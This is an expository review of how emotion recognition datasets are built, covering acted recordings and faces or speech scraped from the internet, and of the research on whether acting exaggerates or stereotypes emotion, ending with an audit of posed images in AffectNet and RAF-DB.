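# Bias in emotion recognition datasets: acted recordings and data scraped from the internet

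## How emotion datasets are made

Emotion recognition is the use of software to assign an emotion label or score to a face, a voice or a text. Its intended uses include health care, assistive robots and driver monitoring. Nearly all of it relies on supervised learning, in which a team gathers thousands of examples, attaches a label such as "angry" to each, and adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model is trained to reproduce the labels and has no access to what anybody felt. If the examples or labels are biased, the model usually is too.

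Most examples in emotion datasets are either acted or scraped from the internet. For acted recordings, a research team asks people to express emotions such as anger or joy for a camera or microphone. For scraped data, a team collects photographs, podcasts or comments that nobody made for emotion research and labels them afterwards. Acted recordings tend to contain clear, intense emotion from few people, while scraped collections cover many people but very unevenly. A dataset is biased when its examples differ systematically from the expressions and people that a system will be used on.

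### What a model takes in and puts out

Facial expression recognition starts from an image or a video. Software finds and crops the face, and the model receives the crop. In FER2013, one of the most used face datasets, the crops are only 48 by 48 grey pixels. Speech emotion recognition starts from a few seconds of one person's voice, sometimes with a transcript. A text system receives a sentence or a short comment. Each system's output depends on the labels the developers chose.

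Emotion datasets most commonly use a short list of categories as labels. The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions in the 1970s (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and most datasets add "neutral". The model scores each category and outputs the one with the highest score. Wang, Song and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Systematic Review on Affective Computing* that Ekman's list rests on the hypothesis that people of all races and cultures share these emotions. Researchers still dispute this hypothesis. A face also may not fit a single category. In *Reliable Crowdsourcing and Deep Locality-Preserving Learning for Expression Recognition in the Wild*, Li, Deng and Du (2017) had about 40 people label each of 29,672 photographs and found that the votes often split between two emotions. They gave such faces compound labels, for example "happily surprised".

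A second scheme scores emotional states on valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal, which is how excited or calm it is. Anger is high in arousal and low in valence, and sadness is low in both. Speech researchers often add dominance, which runs from weak to strong. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, raters score each of the three from 1 to 7 and the dataset keeps the average, according to *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026).

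Valence and arousal ratings are not always independent of emotion categories. For *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017), a dataset of internet faces, annotators picked a category and then clicked a point on a circle with valence and arousal running from −1 to 1. If an annotator chose "happy" and clicked outside a preset region (valence above 0, arousal between −0.2 and 0.5), the software showed a warning. Annotators could overrule it, but the category still influenced the ratings.

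The third scheme, the Facial Action Coding System, describes facial muscle movements as numbered action units, such as unit 6, which raises the cheeks, and unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips. A separate set of rules translates units into emotions, treating 6 and 12 together as a sign of happiness. Human coders need months of training, which makes large datasets expensive. EmotioNet, a collection of a million web images, used software to assign units to 900,000 of them and derived the emotion labels from the units. The software was about 80% accurate on the 100,000 images that experienced coders had labelled by hand. The *RAF-AU Database* (2020) pairs action units with crowd raters' judgements of the same faces, so that researchers can compare the movement with the impression it makes.

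Under any labeling scheme, an example's label can be intended or perceived. An intended label is the emotion the performer was told to express. A perceived label is the emotion that observers, often crowd workers, say they see or hear. If a director asks for fear and most listeners hear surprise, the clip's intended label is fear and its perceived label is surprise, but neither records what the actor felt. A few laboratory projects ask participants about their own feelings. In RECOLA, pairs of people solved a task over a video call and rated their own valence and arousal before and after it.

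### How researchers gather the examples

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) classifies face datasets by where the material came from (for most, a laboratory, the internet or film) and, separately, by whether the expression was acted, induced or natural. Researchers call anything recorded outside the laboratory "in the wild", but the expressions in such recordings may not be spontaneous.

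The simplest way to make an emotion dataset is to ask people to act out emotions. For JAFFE, an early face dataset, ten Japanese women posed the six emotions and a neutral face. Speech researchers usually also have every actor say the same words. The 91 actors of CREMA-D spoke the same 12 sentences in six emotional states and at several levels of intensity, according to *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems*. The 24 professionals of RAVDESS also spoke matching sentences, at normal and strong intensity. Because the words are the same, any difference between an angry clip and a sad clip must come from the delivery. Acting also produces a balanced dataset, since each performer can supply every emotion. However, Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) warn in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* that scripted acting often produces exaggerated or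 stereotyped emotion.

Some acted datasets include improvised speech. IEMOCAP contains about 12 hours of speech from ten actors in two-person dialogues, some scripted and some improvised. MSP-Improv used a similar method with 12 actors. Because nobody can fix in advance what an improvised line will express, these datasets depend on perceived labels. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) counts six annotators for IEMOCAP and 1,496 for MSP-Improv.

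Researchers can also provoke a real reaction. The DISFA dataset contains footage of 27 people watching a four-minute video. In the Belfast recordings, a participant searched inside a black box and the experimenters set off a loud noise. For the speech dataset MuSE, 28 college students talked in response to emotional material, in stressed and unstressed periods. These expressions are closer to spontaneous, but the participants know they are being watched, the groups are small, and the reactions can be faint. Zafeiriou, Papaioannou and colleagues (2016) note in *Facial Affect "in-the-wild"* that the 242 people in AM-FED, who watched Super Bowl commercials in front of their own webcams, moved their faces so little that most action units hardly occur.

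Search engines supply far more faces than acted recordings do. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how the team built FER2013. They combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 queries, and kept the first 1,000 Google images for each. Software then located the faces, and human labellers removed images that did not fit. Each label therefore began as a search word, which people only checked. Because the queries paired emotions with kinds of people, the search engine's ranking also influenced which people represent each emotion.

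AffectNet used the same method on a larger scale, with 1,250 queries in six languages on three search engines, but 12 hired annotators relabelled about 450,000 faces. The search words predicted their labels poorly. Happy faces made up 48.9% of the results for happiness queries, while the results for disgust queries were 2.7% disgusted and 33% happy. Mollahosseini and colleagues think this is because people publish more cheerful pictures of themselves than unhappy ones. Searching for rare emotions therefore still yields few examples, as in FER2013, which has 8,989 happy images and 547 disgusted ones.

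Films offer moving faces with varied lighting and head positions. AFEW contains clips of 330 people, aged 1 to 77, from 54 films. Its makers found the clips with a system that uses the subtitles, and annotators then labelled them. The full name, Acted Facial Expressions in the Wild, is accurate because the emotions are performed but the settings vary as they do in life.

Podcasts and forums provide speech and writing that people produced for their own reasons. Busso and colleagues used machine-learning models to pick promising passages from podcasts and had at least five people rate each one. For *GoEmotions* (2020), Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues used comments from the discussion site Reddit. They removed offensive material, trained a pilot model on 2,200 labelled comments, used it to predict the emotions in the rest, and included fewer comments with the emotions it predicted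 too often. Three raters, or five where the three had no label in common, then read each sampled comment without seeing its author or forum and chose among 27 emotions and neutral. Both projects used models to help select the examples that people rated. Even after the emotions were balanced, admiration is 30 times as frequent as grief in GoEmotions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a study of language models, kept only the training comments with a single label, which left 12,823 neutral examples and 39 of grief.

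"Crowdsourced" has two meanings in this literature. Usually it means that many people, often paid online workers, label existing material. CREMA-D has "crowd-sourced" in its full name because 2,443 raters judged its clips, which actors had performed under controlled conditions. In the other meaning, the crowd makes the recordings. For Emozionalmente, an Italian speech dataset, 431 people recorded acted emotions on their own devices, so microphones and rooms differ from speaker to speaker. Only this second kind of crowdsourcing widens the range of faces or voices. Some projects avoid online crowds for labelling. Mollahosseini and colleagues hired annotators at their university because the quality of crowd labels varied too much, and MSP-Podcast began with crowd workers but later moved to trained students.

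### Twelve widely used datasets

| Dataset | Year | Source | Size | People | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFFE | 1998 | Posed in laboratory | 213 images | 10 | Intended category |
| Emo-DB | 2005 | Acted German sentences | 535 clips | 10 | Intended category |
| IEMOCAP | 2008 | Scripted and improvised dialogue | 10,039 utterances | 10 | Perceived category, valence, arousal, dominance |
| CK+ | 2010 | Mostly posed, in laboratory | 593 videos | 123 | Action units, category |
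| RaFD | 2010 | Posed in laboratory | 8,040 images | 67 | Intended category |
| FER2013 | 2013 | Google image search | 35,887 images | Unknown | Search word, checked by people |
| CREMA-D | 2014 | Acted English sentences | 7,442 clips | 91 | Intended and perceived category, intensity |
| AffectNet | 2017 | Three search engines | About 450,000 labelled images | Unknown | Perceived category, valence, arousal |
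| RAF-DB | 2017 | Flickr | 29,672 images | Thousands | Perceived category, single or compound |
| RAVDESS | 2018 | Acted English sentences | 1,440 speech clips | 24 | Intended category |
| GoEmotions | 2020 | Reddit | 58,009 comments | Unknown | Perceived, 27 emotions plus neutral |
| MSP-Podcast | 2017–2025 | Podcasts | 409 hours | Over 3,641 | Perceived category, valence, arousal, dominance |

The sizes of CK+ and RaFD come from the list of 28 face datasets in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues, 2025), and those of Emo-DB and RAVDESS come from *FedEmoNet*. Counts of older datasets vary a little between publications, and Wang and colleagues give two counts for JAFFE, 213 images in their text and 219 in their table.

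### Why researchers left the laboratory around 2013

Zafeiriou and colleagues explain that posed faces came first because spontaneous ones were hard to collect, interpret and annotate. By the early 2010s, this convenience no longer justified relying on them. Systems already did very well on posed expressions under controlled lighting, while other branches of face analysis were making progress with photographs from outside the laboratory. Deep neural networks, which learn their own visual features from raw images, also needed images of many more people than any laboratory had filmed. FER2013 was a response to that shortage. In its contest, 56 teams competed on the final data, and the top three all used convolutional networks, the deep networks then taking over image recognition. The best reached 71.2% accuracy. The same year, the first competition on expressions in the wild used the AFEW film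 clips as its test. The winning team trained its network on FER2013 images and classified 35.6% of the clips correctly, against 22.4% for the organisers' baseline, a large gain but still a poor score on seven categories. Speech followed some years later, with the first release of MSP-Podcast in November 2017.

Moving out of the laboratory changed both the expressions and the people recorded in emotion datasets, and a dataset can fail to match a system's intended use in either respect. CREMA-D's actors were 20 to 74 years old and came from several ethnic backgrounds, which makes its speakers more representative, but they were acting set sentences. MSP-Podcast has thousands of speakers talking in their own words, but it includes only voices that someone chose to publish. Neither kind of match can be judged until someone specifies who will use the system and where. JAFFE is the clearest example,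 since it shows only ten Japanese women and, as Dominguez-Catena and colleagues point out, its makers never meant it to serve as general training data.

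## Do acted recordings exaggerate emotion?

The usual complaint about acted datasets, which Busso and colleagues repeat, is that performers exaggerate. This complaint combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that acted expressions are stronger than spontaneous ones. The second is that they follow a textbook pattern more closely, so that every angry face has lowered brows and tight lips. The third is that researchers discard unclear takes, so the takes they keep are stronger and more typical than the performances as a whole.

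The claims call for different remedies. A team can ask its actors for quieter performances if the problem is intensity, or keep the takes it would have thrown away if the problem is selection. But neither step will help much if performing an emotion pulls people towards a stereotype whatever they are told.

### How instructions and screening shape a recording

Actors exaggerate partly because researchers ask them to. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul*, note that researchers commonly ask actors to portray strong, mostly negative emotions while speaking neutral sentences. Neutral sentences keep the words from revealing the emotion, but they also force actors to convey it through voice alone. An actor who has only one short sentence in which to sound afraid may exaggerate the fear to make it recognizable.

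Instructions for faces vary more, as Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*. In the Directed Facial Action task, the researcher tells people which facial muscles to move. Other researchers name an emotion, describe a scene to act out, or ask people to remember a personal event and re-enact the feeling. Instructions to move particular muscles produce a stereotyped face almost by definition, because the researcher usually takes the list of muscles from the theory that defines the typical face for each emotion. Performers have much more freedom when they are given a scene to act out.

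Many teams then let performers repeat a line and choose their favourite take, and many drop recordings whose emotion listeners cannot agree on. For example, Wongpithayadisai, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) recorded 200 actors in pairs for the *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus*. The actors spoke set sentences and improvised scenes in five emotional states (neutral, angry, happy, sad and frustrated). Crowd workers labelled the 27,854 utterances, and the team filtered the results to keep the majority agreement score above 0.71. Human accuracy reached 0.772 on the filtered recordings.

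Listeners usually recognise strong emotion more easily than weak emotion, so keeping only the recordings they recognise can raise a dataset's average intensity. Suppose a listener names the intended emotion 90% of the time for high-intensity recordings and 70% of the time for low-intensity ones. A team makes equal numbers of both and keeps a recording only if three independent listeners all name the intended emotion. About 73% of the high-intensity recordings pass (0.9³), but only 34% of the low-intensity ones do (0.7³). High-intensity recordings then make up 68% of the finished dataset, even if no actor exaggerated. The exact share would differ in practice because recordings of the same intensity vary in clarity.

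### Radio interviews and their re-enactments

To isolate the effect of acting on a voice, researchers need the same words spoken in the same situation, once for real and once by an actor. In 1972, Williams and Stevens compared a radio announcer's report of the Hindenburg airship crash with an actor's re-enactment of it. The emotional changes in pitch were larger in the actor's voice. But because the study compared only one announcer with one actor, the difference could come from their individual voices rather than from acting.

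Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011), in *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, repeated the idea with many speakers. They took 80 fragments, averaging about two seconds, from German radio interviews with people who were angry, afraid, sad or joyful. Some were parents talking about the death of a child, and others were furious about an injustice. Then 42 actors, most of them professionals, re-enacted the interviews. Each received a transcript, a description of the situation and the name of the emotion, but did not know which few words the researchers would analyse, so they were not tempted to concentrate all the emotion there.

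The acted speech had the same average pitch and speaking rate as the original speech, although Jürgens and colleagues had expected it to be more stereotyped and more aroused, with higher pitch, faster delivery and more energy in the high frequencies. The actors' vowels had less energy in the high frequencies and a wider first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract), both signs of lower arousal, but the researchers think the actors may simply have spoken more breathily. The only clear result in the expected direction was that pitch varied more in the re-enactments. Acting changed the voice in the same way for all four emotions, so the actors were not exaggerating what distinguishes each emotion.

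These results are stronger evidence against the claim that acted recordings are more intense than against the claim that they are more stereotyped. The analysis of the vowels, which lasted less than a tenth of a second on average, found no difference between emotions such as anger and sadness, so it cannot show whether acting widens those differences. Jürgens and colleagues accept that they could not rule out such an effect.

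Jürgens and colleagues attribute the exaggeration found in earlier studies to the studies' designs. Those studies compared actors with people whose emotions had been induced in a laboratory, for example by having them read sentences meant to evoke a mood. Such methods arouse only weak feelings, so acting looks strong by comparison. The actors also often had to express a single emotion in a single utterance.

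Listeners also had trouble hearing the difference. In *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013) played the radio clips and the re-enactments to 120 people in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The Romanians and Indonesians spoke no German. Listeners correctly identified speech as acted or spontaneous 58.73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 68% of the spontaneous clips as authentic but only about half of the acted clips as acted, so they tended to judge clips authentic. The Germans did a little better than the others, at 62%.

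The same listeners also named the emotion in each clip. If acting made emotions more stereotyped in general, all four emotions should have been easier to recognise in the acted versions. Anger was easier to recognise in the acted versions in all three countries, but sadness was easier to recognise in the spontaneous recordings. Listeners in all three countries also chose "anger" for acted clips more often than expected. Varied pitch is typical of anger, and flat pitch of sadness, so the actors' more varied pitch may have made listeners more likely to choose anger, whatever emotion the actors meant to convey.

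These results did not show whether the differences came from acting itself or from actors' training. Stage performers learn to project their voices, which may alter how they speak. *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice* (Jürgens, Grass and colleagues, 2015) therefore added a third version of the 80 radio clips, recorded by 39 untrained speakers, including students and teachers. Thirty-two German listeners heard each clip.

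| | Radio interviews | Professional actors | Untrained speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners named the right emotion (chance 25%) | 46% | 45% | 43% |
| Listeners judged correctly whether it was acted (chance 50%) | 72.7% | 57.5% | 49.1% |
| Variation in pitch (standard deviation) | 23 Hz | 31 Hz | 33 Hz |

Untrained speakers fooled the listeners more often than professionals did, and for anger, fear and joy the listeners could not detect the untrained speakers' acting better than chance. The professionals' vowels had the unusual quality found in 2011, while the untrained speakers' vowels were in some respects closer to the radio originals. But both groups varied their pitch more than the people on the radio. This may be an effect of reading aloud rather than of emotion, because the performers had not learned the text by heart, and people may vary their pitch more when reading aloud than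 when talking.

Anger was again easier to recognise when professionals acted it. This time the score corrected for listeners who chose one label too often, so a general preference for the answer "anger" cannot fully explain the result. At most, these radio studies support a small stereotype effect for professionally acted anger.

The radio speech may not be fully spontaneous. Some speakers were recalling past events, and anyone talking to a reporter may be performing a little. The true gap between acted and spontaneous speech could therefore be larger than the one measured.

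### Acted and spontaneous speech at the same intensity

The actors in the radio studies had context and a whole passage to work with, but most speech datasets come from actors who had neither. Juslin and colleagues studied this kind of data. They collected 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 existing datasets in five languages and kept the original researchers' classification of each clip as spontaneous or posed. Three speech experts and three students rated the emotional intensity of every clip from 0 to 4.

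The posed clips were more intense, averaging 1.58 against 1.28 for the spontaneous ones. The gap is 0.39 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, and the two groups overlap heavily. Many clips of both kinds were weak, with 781 of the 1,877 rated 1 or less on average. The posed clips also expressed more negative feelings and had better sound. Juslin and colleagues treat these differences as products of study design, because they follow from what researchers ask actors to do and where they record them.

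Juslin and colleagues then tested whether spontaneous and posed clips still differed when their emotional intensity was equal. They drew 117 clips, divided evenly between low, medium and high intensity, and asked 32 students to rate how genuine the emotion sounded on a scale from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66, although the researchers had predicted no significant difference. High-intensity clips sounded more genuine than the others, so strong emotion did not make the acting more obvious. At high intensity, the spontaneous clips had poorer sound and more revealing words, which might have served as hints, but neither feature was related to how genuine a clip sounded across the 117 clips.

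This is a much clearer separation than the 58.73% in the three-country study, most likely because the acting differed. Most posed clips in the 23 datasets came from performers who had to express a named emotion in a set sentence, while the actors in the radio studies had a story and several sentences to tell it in. The tasks also differed, since participants can express slight doubt on a scale but not when choosing between "acted" and "authentic".

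Juslin and colleagues looked for stereotyped patterns by measuring 13 features of the voice in 428 clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness. They tested whether emotion affected each feature differently in posed and spontaneous speech. The effects were similar for most features, but they differed for five at low intensity and three at medium intensity. Some of these differences fit the claim that posed emotion is stereotyped. Posed happiness had a wider pitch range than spontaneous happiness at low intensity, and posed sadness was more even in loudness than spontaneous sadness at medium intensity, which matches the textbook picture of a flat, sad voice. But spontaneous anger was faster than posed anger at low intensity, although speed is a textbook sign of anger. The team had too few high-intensity clips to repeat the test at that level, where stereotyping might be greatest.

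Spontaneous speech can also express emotion clearly. In a final experiment, 17 listeners heard only the 60 spontaneous clips and chose among eight emotions and "other". On average, 72% of them agreed on the most popular answer for high-intensity clips, compared with 58% for medium and 46% for low intensity. Spontaneous speech is often ambiguous because the emotion in it is often weak, but when the emotion is strong, listeners agree about as well as they do on acted speech.

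### Cries and laughter

Studies of nonverbal sounds suggest that acting does not always exaggerate emotion. In *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, Anikin and Lima (2018) compared 362 acted sounds from seven collections with 427 authentic ones. The authentic sounds were higher and more variable in pitch, rougher, and less regular in rhythm. Lavan, Scott and McGettigan (2015) similarly found that spontaneous laughs were higher in pitch and longer than deliberate ones.

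So variable pitch, which was a sign of acting in the radio clips, is a sign of authenticity in screams and laughs. A plausible explanation is that a person telling a reporter about a frightening day is still in a conversation and keeps the voice within its normal range, while someone who screams in fear has largely stopped controlling it. Actors can easily add melody to a sentence, but imitating an uncontrolled voice is much harder. For screams and laughs, at least, acted recordings may understate emotion.

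The 154 listeners in Anikin and Lima's study correctly told authentic from acted sounds 65% of the time. They did best with achievement, anger, fear and pleasure, for which the two kinds of sound also differed most acoustically. The acoustic differences were fairly small for amusement, disgust and sadness. Whether authentic or acted sounds are clearer also depends on the emotion. In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter tested 201 listeners on 14 positive emotions and found no general advantage for either kind.

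A dataset of acted speech therefore cannot replace one of screams and sobs, or the reverse, even when both are labelled "fear". This matters for any system meant to detect people in distress, because actors are worst at imitating the sounds it most needs to recognise.

### Faces

The evidence for exaggeration is much stronger for faces. Krumhuber and colleagues compared nine databases of posed expressions with five of spontaneous ones, in which people reacted to videos or to tasks designed to provoke an emotion. They showed 162 clips from these databases to 124 viewers, who divided 100 points of confidence among six emotions, "other" and "neutral", and rated intensity and naturalness from 1 to 7. A commercial program, FACET, classified the same clips.

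The posed faces were more intense, with an average rating of 4.53 against 3.66, a gap of more than one standard deviation. They also looked less natural, with an average of 3.69 against 4.86. Both viewers and software recognised them better. Across all the clips, viewers' accuracy rose with the intensity of an expression and fell with how natural it looked. A dataset builder who keeps only the faces that viewers recognise will therefore tend to keep the less natural ones.

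In a second study, the team ran FACET on all 3,812 videos of the six emotions. It labelled 70% of the posed clips correctly and 45% of the spontaneous ones. To test the stereotype claim directly, the researchers scored how closely each face matched the typical muscle combinations that the Facial Action Coding System manual gives for its emotion. Posed faces averaged 50.8 and spontaneous faces 34.3. These scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether FACET got the emotion right.

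Some of this evidence is circular. When performers receive instructions based on the theory's muscle combinations, a score for resemblance to those combinations partly measures how well they followed the instructions. The software's higher accuracy on posed clips may also reflect its training, because developers have trained many such programs mostly on typical posed faces. Recording conditions differed too, with people in the spontaneous databases moving their heads more and filling less of the picture. However, the human ratings, which do not depend on the software, show the same pattern.

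The differences among the posed databases show how much the instructions matter. FACET recognised 97% of the expressions in CK (the forerunner of the CK+ dataset) and in ADFES, whose performers followed instructions to make particular expressions. It recognised 34% in GEMEP, in which ten actors played out emotional scenes, about the same as in the spontaneous database DISFA. Yet viewers rated GEMEP among both the most intense and the most natural of the 14 databases. The actors' head movements probably caused some of the software's difficulty. Even so, GEMEP is good evidence that intense acting need not look artificial, and that intensity and stereotyping are separate problems.

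Krumhuber and colleagues compared different people filmed in different places. In *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025), Cong, Yurdum and colleagues removed that difference by filming the same 40 Dutch and 39 Chinese volunteers twice. First the volunteers told stories of times they had felt each of eight emotions. Then they showed, without speaking, how they would express each emotion to someone they knew. They chose the few seconds that best represented each expression, and viewers watched these clips without sound.

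In the first two studies, 470 Dutch and 438 Chinese viewers judged faces from their own country. With eight answers to choose from, viewers who guessed would be right 12.5% of the time. Dutch viewers were right on 32% of the posed clips and 19% of the spontaneous ones, while Chinese viewers were right on 40% and 19%.

| Emotion | Dutch, posed | Dutch, spontaneous | Chinese, posed | Chinese, spontaneous |
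|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 36.6% | 17.1% | 37.0% | 8.1% |
| Disgust | 40.8% | 16.7% | 44.2% | 5.9% |
| Fear | 28.2% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| Sadness | 33.6% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 20.2% |
| Joy | 57.4% | 32.3% | 66.8% | 55.9% |
| Pride | 26.1% | 17.1% | 31.4% | 14.7% |
| Compassion | 21.5% | 19.5% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Love | 17.2% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 11.1% |

Viewers recognised the four negative emotions better than the four positive ones in posed faces, but recognised the positive ones better in spontaneous faces. Without joy, the positive emotions' advantage in spontaneous faces almost disappears in the Dutch clips, though some of it remains in the Chinese ones. Viewers recognised spontaneous disgust, fear and anger least well, and Chinese viewers recognised them less often than they would have by guessing. Cong and colleagues suggest that people hold back negative feelings when they tell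 a story. The volunteers did report feeling the positive emotions more intensely than the negative ones as they spoke.

For dataset builders, the reversal is a bigger problem than the lower recognition rate. Posing adds the most clarity to negative emotions, so a posed dataset gives a false idea of which emotions are hard to read. If acting strengthened every emotion by the same amount, a developer could in principle correct for it.

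The comparison has limits. The researchers did not control the intensity of the facial movements, so they cannot tell how much of the gap comes from stronger expressions and how much from more typical ones. Some volunteers were talking in their spontaneous clips, which hides part of the face. The correct answer for a posed clip is the emotion the volunteer was asked to show, but for a spontaneous clip it is the emotion in the story, even though someone telling a sad story may smile at the listener for part of it.

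The third study, with 1,500 Dutch and Chinese viewers, confirmed that posed faces are easier to recognise, both within and across the two cultures. It also gives unplanned evidence for the selection claim. To keep the study manageable, Cong and colleagues dropped every clip that viewers from the same country had not recognised above chance. This removed 18% of the posed clips and 37% of the spontaneous ones in the Dutch set, and 13% and 51% in the Chinese set. Viewers judging their own culture were right on 24% of the remaining spontaneous clips, compared with 19% before, so the selection made spontaneous faces look clearer than they generally are.

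### Why researchers still use actors

The main argument for using actors is that researchers can control the words and the recording conditions. *Good vibrations*, a review of vocal expressions of positive emotions, adds that acted sounds can be measured more accurately. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues list privacy and copyright concerns among the drawbacks of natural speech collections.

Actors can also supply emotions that are rarely recorded in spontaneous speech. Juslin and colleagues collected more spontaneous clips than posed ones because intense spontaneous speech is scarce. When listeners judged the intense spontaneous clips, 45% of their answers were anger, 24% were sadness and only 3% were happiness. A developer who wants a system to recognise great joy in a voice would find few spontaneous examples in those collections.

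A deeper defence of acted recordings is that everyday expression is itself partly performed, a point Jürgens and colleagues make in their 2015 study. People smile to be polite and hide irritation from their employers. Juslin and colleagues treat the difference between posed and spontaneous speech as a matter of degree, and actors often use techniques that make them feel some of the emotion they portray. On this view, there is no entirely unperformed expression for acting to distort.

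Defenders of acted datasets are right that the line between acted and natural emotion is blurred, but this does not make the datasets representative. People usually perform emotion for different reasons in daily life than they do for a dataset. An employee who hides her irritation wants nobody to notice it, while an actor wants every listener to recognise the anger. A system trained on acted recordings therefore gets few examples of hidden emotion like the employee's.

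The claim that acted recordings are more intense than spontaneous ones has the best support, at least for the datasets that researchers have built. The difference is small for speech and large for faces. Acting does not always exaggerate, though. Performers who had context and a full passage did not sound more aroused than the people they imitated, and actors' cries may be less intense than real ones. The claim that acted expressions are stereotyped holds for posed faces, especially those made by following instructions to move particular muscles, but has only weak support in speech. Selecting recordings for recognisability does distort acted datasets, but it distorts spontaneous ones even more. It is unknown how much of the exaggeration in acted datasets comes from this selection, because none of these comparisons examined the takes that performers had rejected. Listeners in Juslin and colleagues'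 study found acted speech less genuine even at equal intensity, so recordings will still differ from ordinary talk if a team only asks its actors to tone down their performances.

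## Posed and acted faces in images scraped from the internet

Researchers turned to the internet partly to get away from acting, and many have treated scraped faces as spontaneous. Peng, Xia and colleagues (2016) collected web images by keyword search and presented them as a database of natural expression. *Facial Expression Editing with Continuous Emotion Labels* (2020) describes the faces in AffectNet as "mostly natural and spontaneous". But a team that scrapes the web does not know how each photograph was made. A photograph may show a model paid to look furious, an actor in a film or a family told to smile. Teams' search methods also make these posed and acted pictures more likely to enter a dataset than a candid photograph of an angry person.

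### From search word to label

AffectNet's team wrote 362 search phrases in English, such as "furious young lady". Literal translations worked badly, so native speakers of the other five languages wrote their own phrases, looked through the results, and kept the phrases that returned a high share of human faces showing the intended emotion. This saves labelling work, but it favours phrases that return unmistakable expressions over those that return faint or ambiguous ones.

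Search engines find images largely through the text around them, such as captions and file names, so a search for an emotion usually finds a face only if someone has described it in words. Stock photo agencies do this routinely because they sell pictures by subject. Film stills and press photographs of celebrities also come with captions. People who photograph a friend in a real rage seldom publish the picture, and are unlikely to describe the emotion in a caption if they do.

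Mollahosseini and colleagues considered stock photographs unnaturally posed, so they listed popular stock sites and removed all results from those sites. This filter works by website, so it cannot catch a stock picture that a newspaper or blog has republished. Watermarked images still reached the annotators, who had to mark any picture with a watermark across the face as "non-face". That category also includes drawings and detection errors, and contains 88,895 images in total. Goodfellow and colleagues describe no stock-photo filter for FER2013.

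Software then found a face and placed 66 landmark points on it in just over a million images from AffectNet's 1.8 million web addresses, which favours faces that are easy to see. The team ran Microsoft's face analysis program on 50,000 of these images. The program found a covered mouth in about 1% of them and covered eyes in 0.5%. It also found eye make-up on 51% of the faces, although about half of the faces were men's. Even if the program overestimates make-up, the figure suggests that many of these people had prepared for a camera.

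Labelling removed more everyday expressions. AffectNet's annotators could label a face "none" if it looked bored, tired or focused, and they did so for 35,322 images. Mollahosseini and colleagues think these faces show very subtle emotions. They trained their classifiers only on the other eight categories (the six basic emotions, neutral and contempt).

The search phrase could also influence the final label. Two annotators labelled each image in AffectNet's test set, and they disagreed on 39.3% of them. If one annotator had chosen the emotion in the search phrase, the team used that label. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, or about 12% of the test images. For example, if one annotator labelled a face neutral and the other labelled it angry, the final label was angry if the search phrase was "furious young lady".

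Li and colleagues built RAF-DB by searching the photo-sharing site Flickr for words such as "giggle", "cry", "terrified" and "expressionless". Flickr's users mostly upload their own pictures, so RAF-DB probably contains fewer film stills and agency photographs than AffectNet. But many people in private photographs know they are being photographed.

### An audit of AffectNet and RAF-DB

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) measured how much posing remains after all these steps. They know of no earlier audit of this kind. They drew 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and judged whether each expression was posed.

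The researchers used action units to classify smiles. A smile with parted lips counted as genuine if the cheeks were raised and as posed if they were not. They found no established method for other expressions, so they looked for signs of staging. An image counted as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, or if the background was one plain colour, as in many stock photographs. It also counted as posed if the person was both looking straight at the camera and lit by bright light other than sunlight.

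By these criteria, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample was posed (95% confidence interval 41.3% to 51.6%), as was 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample (30.4% to 40.2%). Across both samples, the figure was 40.9%. The paper repeats AffectNet's interval for this combined figure, which must be a mistake because 40.9% lies outside it. The sample sizes imply an interval of about 37% to 44%.

Khan and Stinson also tested and rejected the hypothesis that in-the-wild data contains no posed images. A single posed image would disprove it, so the test adds little. The audit is useful for the shares it reports, which depend on how the sample was drawn and on the criteria used to classify the images.

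The sample has equal numbers of images for each emotion, so its shares of posed images do not describe the whole datasets. Happy faces make up one-eighth of the AffectNet sample but 46% of the images with an emotion label in AffectNet. If 70% of the happy images and 43% of the others are posed, the posed share would be about 46% in the sample and 55% in the whole dataset. If 30% of the happy images and 49% of the others are posed, the share in the sample would be nearly the same, but the share in the dataset would be about 40%. Khan and Stinson report only one share for each dataset, so their results fit both cases.

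### Can raised cheeks identify a genuine smile?

The smile criterion is the most contested. A Duchenne smile raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. *The Duchenne smile*, an early study of these smiles, found that they were more common during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and that, unlike other smiles, they went with reports of positive feelings. A link like this can hold on average and still be a poor guide to a single photograph.

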